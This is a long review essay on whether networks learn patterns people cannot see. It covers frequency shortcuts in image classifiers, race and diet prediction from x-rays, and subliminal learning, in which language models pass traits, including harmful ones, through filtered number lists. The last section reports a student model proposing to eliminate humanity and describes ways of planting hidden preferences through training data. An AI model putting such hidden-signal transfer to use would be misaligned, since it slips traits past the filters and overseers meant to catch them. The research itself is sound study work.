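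For CIFAR-10, Ramesh and colleagues estimated that different bands share a lot of redundant and synergistic information, and that only the strongest band has much unique information. The estimate assumes that pictures and labels follow a joint normal distribution, which they admit could be a poor approximation. Their formula sets the redundant information, R, equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). The weaker band in any pair then has no unique information by definition, so the result about unique information isn't a discovery about the pictures.

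The accuracies are better evidence of redundancy. If two networks trained on different bands each classify 60 percent of the test pictures correctly, their correct answers must overlap on at least 20 percent of the pictures. Either band is sufficient to classify those pictures. This supports the existence link, because cutting out one level of detail leaves other predictive detail in the data.

### Why training favours strong signals

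Networks tend to learn smooth, slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. *Spectral methods* (2026) recounts that two groups discovered this at about the same time by tracking which parts of a target function a network had fitted during training. "Frequency" here means how quickly the correct output changes as the input changes, not the spatial frequency of a picture. A network could need a very smooth function to read fine grain, or a rapidly varying one to read average brightness.

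The speed of learning connects the two kinds of frequency. If a linear model predicts a number from several uncorrelated inputs, and training minimises half the average squared error with step size η, each step multiplies the error in an input's weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is that input's variance. With a step size of 0.5, the error halves at every step for an input with a variance of 1, but takes about 1.4 million steps to halve for an input with a variance of one millionth. A larger step size hardly helps, because any value above 2 would make the error in the high-variance input's weight grow at every step.

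Data with such unequal variances are called ill-conditioned. In all the tasks that Ramesh and colleagues studied, the largest variance was more than a million times the smallest. Their ImageNet networks trained for roughly 100,000 steps, which would reduce the error in the linear example's weak weight by only 5 percent. Deep networks rescale signals internally and don't behave exactly like this model. The same number of steps was enough for a network to learn from the band between 30 and 45 when trained on that band alone. Competition between signals probably matters as well as faintness, because once the strong signals give the right answer for most pictures, little penalty is left to drive the learning of weaker ones.

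The theory for neural networks similarly describes a network by a set of basic functions, each with a number that controls how fast the matching part of the error shrinks. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that researchers have proved spectral bias for very wide two-layer networks, first for evenly spread inputs and later for uneven ones. Current image networks have many more layers, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

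Longer training might increase a network's use of fine detail. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes how the rapidly varying part of the error can remain after the total error has stopped falling noticeably. A developer who tracks only the total would not see that the network is still learning faint patterns. But longer training does not always recover fine detail. In *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026), an image generator reproduced the right amount of coarse structure by the end of training but still lacked some fine detail, which the paper attributes to too much emphasis on low frequencies early on. Neither result comes from an image classifier, so neither shows whether a longer run would have raised the 0.1 percent.

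### Shortcuts that belong to one class

A network trained to classify images can learn either coarse or fine patterns first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) built four artificial datasets of four classes each. In every dataset, one class contained waves from a single frequency band, and the band differed between datasets. A ResNet18 always learned this class first, even when its waves came from the highest band, so how distinctive a pattern was mattered more than how coarse it was.

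They found the same in photographs. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, zebra pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures are weak at almost all frequencies. The network learned these two classes faster than the others.

Wang and colleagues then looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class. They removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They then tested the network on pictures that kept only the 5 percent of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most. If the network still recognised the class but also assigned pictures of other things to it, they took this as evidence of a shortcut. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of the class's pictures that the network still recognised, and the second is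 the share of all other pictures that it wrongly put in that class.

| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 8% / 0.4% |
| ResNet50 | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 54% / 22% |
| VGG16 | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% | 18% / 1% |

The larger ResNet50 lost most of the zebra shortcut but acquired one for airliners. The transformer ViT-B recognised 92 percent of container ships from frequencies that Wang and colleagues had selected using a ResNet18, and wrongly applied the label to 25 percent of other pictures. They conclude that greater capacity does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. However, some of the wrong labels may occur because a network gives the same default answer to any badly damaged picture. VGG16 labelled 42 percent of the other pictures as container ships.

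To test the shortcuts, Wang and colleagues collected drawings, sculptures and toys of related objects. They paired zebras with horses, which have a similar shape but no stripes, and counted "zebra" as the right answer for a horse. ResNet18 gave that answer 3 percent of the time. They treat this as a failure to learn the animal's shape, but it is reasonable for a classifier not to call a horse a zebra. Fishing vessels are a better example. ResNet18 labelled 43 percent of them "container ship", above its average of 37 percent for the collection, and Wang and colleagues argue that shared texture made the network falsely appear to generalize.

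Some of these shortcuts are easy to name. Zebra stripes, for example, are a known concept, although the network's use of them was a discovery. Finding such shortcuts in full-sized datasets requires a faster search. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) proposes one that first tests large patches of the frequency spectrum, then subdivides those that a model relies on heavily.

A network can also rely on a fine pattern rather than a plainly visible one. In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) altered 10,000 photographs of faces by darkening rows of pixels by 10 percent in a regular pattern, which made fine stripes, and adding a small white square at a random place. A small transformer had to distinguish these photographs from unaltered ones, and either clue would have been enough. It scored 100 percent, and maps of its attention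 covered the striped areas but not the square. After a smoothing filter removed the stripes, a network trained on the filtered photographs scored 99.8 percent, and its attention maps covered the square.

Attention maps are an imperfect guide to what a network uses. The stripes also had the advantage of covering the whole picture, besides being finer, while the square covered less than half a percent of it. Still, the experiment shows that people and networks can use different clues to solve the same task, and that we can't tell from near-perfect accuracy which clue a network has learned.

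### Comparing networks with people

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to pictures at selected frequencies instead of removing waves from them. Noise should reduce accuracy most at the frequencies where the viewer is getting useful information. They had 14 people and 76 trained networks sort grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "clock". For each of seven frequency bands, they found how much noise it took to reduce accuracy to 50 percent, and fitted a bell curve to the results. The width of the curve shows how wide a range of frequencies the viewer is sensitive to.

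For people, the range was one octave wide, meaning that its upper limit is twice its lower limit. Earlier experiments had found a similar width for recognising letters. The networks' ranges were wider, from 2.3 octaves (a factor of about 5 in frequency) for a transformer to almost 6 octaves (a factor of almost 64) for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Every network was therefore vulnerable to noise in both coarse and fine detail that people could see past.

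Adversarial training increased resistance to deliberate attacks but further widened the range of frequencies at which ordinary noise caused errors. Relying less on non-robust features therefore does not make a network more like a person in every respect. Among all the networks, those with narrower ranges tended to rely more on shape.

These widths are approximate because Subramanian and colleagues used only five noise levels and bands spaced one octave apart. Noise can also disrupt a network at frequencies that don't help it. Subramanian and colleagues point out that adding noise to pictures gives different results from filtering them, even in people, so a wide range of sensitivity does not by itself prove that networks use more kinds of detail.

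Their measurements also suggest that people may recognise more in the 30-to-45 band than Ramesh and colleagues assumed. People are typically most sensitive to noise at 28 to 56 cycles per picture, a range that includes most of the band. If they depend on these frequencies, they may be able to recognise things from the band alone, especially at higher contrast. The 65 percent accuracy shows that the band is predictive, but a recognition test with people would be needed to show that they can't see its patterns.

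### Shortcuts in the coarsest detail

Harmful proxies can also have the lowest frequencies. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied pictures in which texture matters more than the outline of an object in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. Their main tests used pictures of fabrics and ground surfaces, microscope images of bowel tissue, and a mixture of real and AI-generated pictures. They used a close relative of the Fourier transform to split each picture into waves, then removed the waves step by step, starting with the coarsest. At each step, they trained a new ResNet-50 on the filtered pictures.

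Removing the coarsest waves improved accuracy on ordinary test pictures by up to 10 percent. When Şirin and colleagues added artificial fog, which mainly disturbs these low frequencies, the improvement reached 40 percent. Networks trained on complete pictures had based most of their decisions on a few coarse components, although the finer ones predicted the class better. For ground surfaces, the lowest component alone, which is the average level of each colour, accounted for 28 percent of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where the shape of the object matters more, removing coarse waves raised accuracy by only 0.6 percent.

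The improvement is stronger evidence that networks rely on a poor clue than a drop in accuracy would be. A network can do badly on filtered pictures just because they look unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity cannot explain why a network trained without the coarse waves does better. Şirin and colleagues describe these waves as background features such as shading and camera effects. Networks learn these simple features quickly, and once the features have reduced the penalty, training does less to make them learn the many fine patterns that are more reliable.

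Removing coarse waves affected large pretrained networks differently. Şirin and colleagues left each network unchanged and trained only a final classifying layer on top. On ground surfaces, the removal improved the accuracy of DINOv2 (86 million weights) by up to 1.5 percent on ordinary pictures and 4 percent on corrupted ones. DINOv3 (840 million weights) kept about the same accuracy when the first few waves were removed. CLIP (151 million weights), which learned from pictures paired with text, became much less accurate. Şirin and colleagues interpret this as a heavy bias towards coarse detail, but CLIP's main network could not adapt to the filtered pictures. They suggest that CLIP's simpler training pictures and use of captions made it more dependent on coarse detail, so these models differ in more than size.

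On the bowel tissue, a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights rose from 84 to 88 percent after the coarse waves were removed. CONCH, a pretrained medical network with 307 million weights, reached 82 percent, and Hibou-L, another of about the same size, reached 90. The harmful clue is like the brightness added by the hospital scanner, which blurring leaves in place. Blurring would also have removed some of the texture the network should have used.

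## Can a network recognise something after every known cue is ruled out?

Wang and colleagues could name the zebra's stripes once they had found them. Cues in some medical images are harder to identify, because a network can predict a label that experts don't know how to read from the image. Researchers therefore have to list the cues they suspect and rule them out one at a time. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) did this for race, using patients' self-reported race and treating it as a social category, not a biological one.

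They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient from the group above a random patient outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For x-rays, the networks' AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and they stayed above 0.9 when a network trained on one hospital's chest x-rays was tested on another's. On chest CT scans, a network scored 0.96 within the collection it was trained on, and 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources. On mammograms, the score was 0.81. The main networks were small, with about 21 million weights in ResNet34, 8 million in DenseNet-121 and 5 million in EfficientNet-B0.

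Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images. Gichoya and colleagues describe this as a widely held but tacit belief, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of radiologists' accuracy would be.

### Testing the suspected cues

Body shape was one possible cue, but a model given only each patient's body-mass index (weight relative to height) scored 0.55. When Gichoya and colleagues compared patients within the same weight group, the image networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99. For mammograms, the researchers suspected breast density, but a model given density alone scored 0.54, and one given density and age scored 0.61.

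Some diseases are more common in some racial groups than others, so a network might detect the disease and infer race from it. Models given the diagnostic labels without the x-rays scored at most 0.61. On x-rays in which doctors had found nothing wrong, the image network scored 0.91 to 0.95.

Black patients also have denser bones on average. To hide this difference, Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightest pixels at 60 percent of full intensity and trained new networks on the result. For Black patients, the networks scored 0.96 on one collection and 0.945 on another. If the networks were detecting the effects of hardship accumulated over a lifetime, they should identify race more easily in older patients, but they did about equally well at all ages. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body shape scored 0.65.

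These tests rule out less than they seem to. Gichoya and colleagues could not check whether some bone remained visible after the capping. They also report an AUC of only 0.75 for a network trained on data with equal disease distribution. The drop could mean that disease matters more than the labels suggest, or the balanced dataset may have been smaller. The combined model used facts from patients' records, such as body-mass index, which does not show how fat and muscle are distributed as an x-ray does.

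A network can also combine many weak cues into an accurate prediction. If a cue's values form a bell curve of the same width in each group, with averages d standard deviations apart, its AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Combining n independent cues of equal strength multiplies d by √n. A cue with an AUC of 0.61 has a d of about 0.4, and 35 such cues together reach an AUC of 0.95. If each cue has an AUC of only 0.55, about 170 are needed. Real cues overlap, so more would be needed in practice, but a network with thousands of input pixels could plausibly find that many. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features may be partly responsible.

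### Filtering, cropping and covering the x-rays

If a network recognised race from only one part of the image or one level of detail, removing that part or detail should stop it from recognising race. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) give detailed results in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, for chest x-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one Boston hospital. In some tests they trained a new network on altered x-rays, and in others they showed altered x-rays to a network trained on normal ones. Ranges in the table cover different patient groups or different parts of the image.

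| Change to the x-ray | New network trained on altered x-rays? | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.93–0.94 |
| Brightest pixels capped | Yes | 0.96 |
| One of nine squares blanked | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one of nine squares kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Reduced to 4 by 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Lungs blanked | No | 0.85–0.87 |
| Everything except the lungs blanked | No | 0.68–0.74 |
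| Area that most influenced the network blanked | No | 0.79–0.88 |
| Blurred | No | 0.59–0.64 |

The preprint and the journal version differ on some of the tests done without retraining. For images with the most influential area blanked out, Gichoya and colleagues report only that AUCs were at least 0.67, and for blurred x-rays they give 0.64 to 0.72. They also write that one ninth of the image is usually enough to match performance on the whole image almost exactly. This somewhat overstates the result, since only the top three squares reached 0.87 or 0.88, while the middle three reached about 0.81.

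Filtering by spatial frequency gave similar results. Banerjee and colleagues kept or removed bands of frequencies, where higher numbers mean finer detail, and trained new networks each time to predict race. A network scored 0.86 from a coarse band between 10 and 25, and 0.84 from a fine band between 100 and 125. With everything between 10 and 150 removed, a network still scored 0.82. When only fine detail remained, the radiologists on the team could not tell that some of the pictures were x-rays. Race was predictable from several bands separately, as were the objects in the ImageNet photographs that Ramesh and colleagues filtered.

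Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making a medical network "colorblind" by removing the features that reveal race could be impossible. Their experiments support this for features removed from the image. They removed suspected cues from the images or compared patients who shared them, and in most tests a new network could then learn whatever was left. This is strong evidence for the existence link. The rows without retraining are relevant to continued use, because the same network still predicted race fairly well after the lungs were removed from the images. None of the experiments removed anything from a trained network's weights or representations, where removal works differently.

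### How the x-ray was taken

The unexplained cue may come from how the x-ray was made, since patient positioning, machines and image processing settings can differ between groups. Gichoya and colleagues considered this unlikely to be the main explanation because networks did well on x-rays from other hospitals, and also when all the training images came from a single hospital or type of equipment. They add that in two of the collections every patient went through the same process, "presumably independently of race".

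Later work challenges that presumption. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that the settings used to take and process an x-ray affect what a network predicts about race. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) had found, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, that networks more often called sick patients healthy when the patients came from under-served groups, including Black patients. Lotter reduced this underdiagnosis bias by adjusting for the differences in settings.

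Lotter's result is the best reason to doubt that the signal is mysterious, because it links part of the signal to acquisition settings, which hospital staff choose and can record. It also shows that an adjustment can reduce underdiagnosis without first removing every trace of race from the image. But acquisition settings explain only part of the signal, and a network may still be able to recognise race after the adjustment.

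One such setting is the direction of the x-ray beam. In the data behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the beam went from front to back in 76 percent of White patients' x-rays and 69 percent of Black patients'. A classifier given only the beam direction would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.54, so the difference is too small to account for much on its own. The study also generated x-rays that a race classifier rated as more or less likely to show a Black patient. Experts noticed that the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs in the x-rays rated more likely to show a Black patient. Collarbone position depends partly on posture and beam direction, so the lower collarbones may be a visible effect of beam direction.

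Overall brightness is another possible cue. Gichoya and colleagues found that average pixel values predicted race no better than chance (AUC 0.5). *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a later study that did predict race from brightness alone, by counting the pixels of each shade of grey and ignoring their positions. Averaging had removed this signal, so a negative result for a suspected cue depends on how finely researchers measured it.

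More recently, *RadDiff* (2026) tried to put the cues into words. It trained a small image transformer on 5,000 chest x-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients, kept the x-rays for which the network predicted the patient's race with more than 95 percent confidence, and described how the groups differed. It attributes the network's success largely to non-biological factors, such as how the x-rays were taken. These descriptions suggest cues to test, but the selection favours the easiest cases, and a visible difference between two sets of x-rays need not be the one the network uses.

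### Beer, beans and knees

In race recognition, biology and hospital practice are hard to separate. *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024) uses labels for which a biological explanation would be absurd. Hill, Koback and Schilling trained ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights, on more than 25,000 knee x-rays from a large American osteoarthritis study to predict whether patients avoided beer and whether they avoided refried beans. The network scored an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

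Hospitals can create such a link even if the knee shows no trace of diet. In a hypothetical study with two equally large clinics, 60 percent of patients at the first avoid beer, compared with 40 percent at the second. If the clinics use different x-ray machines, a network that has learned only to tell the machines apart can rank every patient from the first clinic above every patient from the second. Its AUC for predicting beer avoidance is then 0.60.

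Hill and colleagues found such cues, including differences in equipment and markers of the clinical site. ZME Science reports that after extensive preprocessing of the images, the networks still detected patterns that people cannot see.

Even with the cues identified, attempts to eliminate the biases were "only marginally successful", according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Hill says in it that a model prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored, and that the algorithm could even predict the year of an x-ray. This resembles what happened with race, except that here the remaining cues almost certainly have an ordinary explanation. Hill's claim is also about what a network learns when one cue is unavailable during training, so it doesn't show that a trained network would switch to another cue by itself.

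The knee x-rays partly support the wider claim. They are evidence that an ordinary, modestly sized network can find predictive patterns that no person would look for, although the company that made a machine is a familiar concept.

### Do networks that diagnose disease use race?

The networks in the race experiments were trained to predict race. In practice, a hospital is more likely to want race kept out of a network that diagnoses disease. Banerjee and colleagues therefore trained a DenseNet-121 only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a probe to predict race from its representations. The probe scored 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. The researchers warned that networks trained for other tasks are likely to learn racial cues and use them in their decisions. The journal version of the paper omits this test.

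These scores do not show that the network learned race because it helps with diagnosis, or that the network uses race at all. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which probes predicted race from networks trained to detect disease about as well as from a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Since the ImageNet network was never trained on x-rays, much of what a probe finds may be a by-product of representing images in detail.

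Probe scores also depend heavily on the data. Sutariya and Petersen trained the same type of network to detect disease, but used only frontal views, kept one x-ray per patient and balanced the test set by race and disease. Their probe scored 0.64, but several things changed at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues that scored 0.66 after retraining only the final layers of a network on a small collection. That method is closer to a probe than to training a whole network to read race, which may be why the score is so much lower than the one Gichoya and colleagues got.

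Sutariya and Petersen also tried to remove racial cues from the x-rays before training, either by cropping the picture to a box around the lungs or by blanking everything outside the lungs. The table shows results on x-rays from a hospital whose data they had not used in training. The last column is the average difference between racial groups in how accurately the network diagnosed disease.

| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Difference between groups |
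|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Outside of lungs blanked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race harder for a probe to read with little loss in diagnostic performance. But on new x-rays from the original hospital, cropping left the race score at 0.64 and slightly widened the difference between groups. Blanking reduced the race score most at the second hospital but did not narrow the difference there. A probe's race score is therefore a poor guide to how fair the network is to patients. A lower score at a new hospital may also mean that the probe transferred badly, not that the information was gone.

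*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* offers a better test of whether networks use an attribute. It measures how strongly they encode the attribute and whether unfairness increases with the strength of the encoding. If a network encodes race but its errors do not depend on how strongly it does so, the encoding is probably harmless.

Foundation models, which learn from a very large collection of data and then serve as the basis for many medical tasks, may carry more of this information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) examined one in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, using 127,118 chest x-rays from 42,884 patients. They found larger differences between racial groups in its representations than in those of a network trained for a single disease. The two networks also had different training data and methods, so the comparison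 cannot isolate the effect of size.

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 detection methods to seven image networks, including the medical foundation models RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP. Six or seven methods detected race in one collection and five in another. However, three of the 13 also gave a positive result every time on random data with no such signal. Without those three, the counts fell to three or four of the remaining ten methods in the first collection and two in the second. These newer models probably contain demographic information, but the results are weak evidence about how much and do not identify the cue.

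### Diagnosing a chest without the lungs

Networks can predict disease, as well as race, after the relevant part of an image has been removed. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) describes a DenseNet-121 trained to identify five conditions from chest x-rays in which a blank box covered the lungs. It scored at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. Models given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the x-ray scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia.

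Sourget and colleagues also tested networks trained on whole x-rays, without retraining them, on images with parts removed. For all five conditions, the networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. This is direct evidence for the use link, since the networks must have relied on something outside the region a doctor would name first. Some of that information may be medically relevant. Fluid can collect just outside the outline of the lungs, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers kept a box around the lungs instead of the exact outline. But for pneumonia, the score stayed above chance until almost the whole image was blank.

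Adding a disease to an x-ray can reveal as much about a network as removing an organ. *RoentMod* is a tool that edits x-rays to show a chosen disease. When it added a single disease to x-rays of healthy chests, existing networks, including foundation models, also raised their estimates for other diseases. Some of this increase could be reasonable because diseases occur together, but it means that a network's "pneumonia" output does not respond only to pneumonia.

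The same masking experiment gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. The networks seem to rely on this known cue. New networks scored 0.78 with only the disc, compared with 0.68 from whole pictures and 0.58 or lower without the disc.

Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one of the two groups, healthy or sick. The network trained on discs alone separated the groups perfectly. The size of the hole in the mask had become a cue, though disc size by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. Masking a known feature can therefore introduce a new proxy, and a network that still gets the right answer may be relying on the shape of the mask.

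## Do language models pick up patterns that people cannot see?

A language model can learn things from a text that nobody would expect from reading it. In the best-studied case, researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls and have it continue some lists of numbers. They then train a second copy of the model, the student, on the results. The student often starts to name the owl as its favourite animal, although it has trained only on numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

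*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher gets a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) to love a certain animal. It then continues thousands of number sequences. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and use the rest to fine-tune the student, that is, to train an already trained model a little further. The student never sees the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 replies for each animal, then asked the student 50 questions about favourite animals, 100 times each.

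In the original experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Students of a neutral teacher named it 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the preference. Harmful traits also passed to students. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports that harmful traits still passed to students after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

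Other language models did no better than people at finding the trait in the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues asked models to judge the data and also put hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt, but neither method identified the trait. The signal affected models trained on the numbers but not models that only read them.

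The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs help to classify real frogs. The patterns in the number lists, by contrast, exist because a particular model wrote the lists, and they carry no information about real owls. The number-list experiments are therefore evidence that models can learn patterns nobody has named, but they do not show that such patterns are common in ordinary human writing.

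### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a mathematical argument that depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ in those weights. For any input, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a table that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size η, its first step is

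S = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is Δ·S = η‖JΔ‖², which is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. So if the teacher's change was a small step that lowered a penalty for not loving owls, a small student step will also lower that penalty or leave it unchanged, whatever the inputs are about.

An invented model with two adjustable weights shows how this can happen. Its score for "owl" is w₁, and the rest of the network happens to make its score for "087" equal to w₁ + 2w₂. If a teacher's w₁ rises by 0.1, its score for "087" also rises by 0.1. Training a student to match that one score raises the student's w₁ by 0.02 and w₂ by 0.04, because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the score. The student's score for "owl" therefore rises by a fifth as much as the teacher's did. In a different network, the score for "087" might instead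 be 2w₂ − w₁, and the same training would lower the score for "owl".

The argument covers only one small step of training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed longer training in small networks for handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs, which stand for nothing, yet it read digits with an average accuracy of 55 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The steps that matched the extra outputs also helped with digits 78 percent of the time, but the direction for matching the outputs and the direction for reading digits were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Many small effects in a consistent direction seem to add up over training. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a similar design and finds that the alignment weakens when there are far fewer extra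 outputs than features used to compute them.

Identical starting weights are sufficient for this argument but may not be necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether they are, using Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. Pythia's developers trained several versions of it, changing either the random starting weights or the order of the training text. Tang and colleagues counted the students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal. The table shows gains for those students only, in percentage points over a matching control. OLMo is a separate family of models with a different design.

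| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same random weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different random weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is well above chance, so a trait can pass between unrelated models. But the typical gain falls from 35 points to about 1 when the models share neither random weights nor text order. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often required training the student for so long that it got worse at ordinary language. For practical purposes, the original finding stands, and the main concern is transfer between closely related models.

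### Which numbers carry the trait?

A token is a piece of text that a language model handles as a unit, such as a word or a three-digit number. A model uses a list of numbers to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores of unrelated tokens can overlap, much as features do in superposition. In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that subliminal learning works through entangled tokens, whose scores rise together for no meaningful reason. For example, if "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher that prefers owls writes 087 more often, and learning to write 087 more often raises the student's score for "owl".

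Schrodi and colleagues found that token entanglement could not fully explain the effect, because a student trained only on tokens that were not entangled still picked up the trait. They traced the signal to "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. When they masked these tokens so that the student did not learn to predict them, the effect largely disappeared.

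The order of the numbers matters more in some models than in others. In GPT-4.1 nano and two open models, shuffling the numbers across replies sharply reduced the effect. Tang and colleagues removed even more structure by counting how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then filling new lists with numbers drawn independently at those rates. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia-160M, but only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models with about a billion weights. Anyone could find the Pythia signal by tallying the numbers and comparing them with a neutral model's, but they couldn't tell from the counts that the change had to do with elephants or dogs.

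The signal can arise without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used a computer's random number generator to write the lists. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's tendency to name the elephant, masked the 27 percent of numbers that would reduce it most, and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the rest. The model's rate of naming the elephant rose from 17 to 80 percent. Masking a random selection of the numbers left the rate roughly unchanged.

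Long and Paulo describe their work as a preliminary note and say they are unsure why the method works. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between versions that differed only in random seed and data order. The pattern in this experiment therefore reflects one network's quirks, as do the alterations that Nakkiran built to fool one image network and no other.

### One added direction

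Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside the models. They asked a model for numbers with and without an instruction to love cats, then subtracted its average representation without the instruction from its average with it. The difference is a steering vector, a direction that can be added to a model's representations to change its behaviour. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, and the smaller Gemma-3-4b.

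When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher was still told to love cats. When they added the direction to a model without that instruction, its numbers did pass on the trait. Fine-tuning shifted the student's representations in nearly the same direction. Resetting the student's value along its learned direction to what it had been before fine-tuning removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

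They propose that adding a cat direction makes the model more likely to mention cats and, by accident, slightly changes the numbers it writes. Filtering removes the mentions of cats from the data but leaves the altered numbers. When the student learns to write those numbers, it acquires the direction that produced them, along with the preference for cats. This also explains why the effect is weak between unrelated models, since the same direction would alter their numbers differently.

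If this account is right, a preference for an animal should transfer to a student only if adding that animal's direction can make the model name it. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals in each of three models. In Qwen, adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name them, and students did not acquire those preferences. Across the animals, the effect of adding the direction and the transfer to students had a rank correlation of 0.75. Students also learned random directions from a teacher's numbers, without any visible change in their preferences.

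In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) also steered teachers by adding directions at chosen layers, and tracked where the student's representations moved. Nief and colleagues report that steering transfers traits more consistently than a written instruction does.

Hadley and Gultepe agree with Blank and colleagues about steered teachers but not about teachers that were only given an instruction. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of steered teachers developed a matching direction at the layer where the researchers had added it to the teacher. Students of instructed teachers often acquired equally strong preferences, but without a matching direction. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe took their cat direction from requests to talk about cats, while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the instruction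 the teacher received. That difference does not as easily explain a second test, in which Hadley and Gultepe froze the student's weights and trained only a single added direction on the instructed teacher's numbers. The student did not acquire the trait. An instruction changes representations in every layer, and a single direction in one layer may not capture those changes well.

Hadley and Gultepe also asked whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful. A model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such links carried the trait, adding random noise to the weights should weaken both the links and the effect. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that accidental structure in the weights plays a key role. However, they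 ran only one version of this test, and the noise could also have strengthened the effect by making the model's preferences easier to shift.

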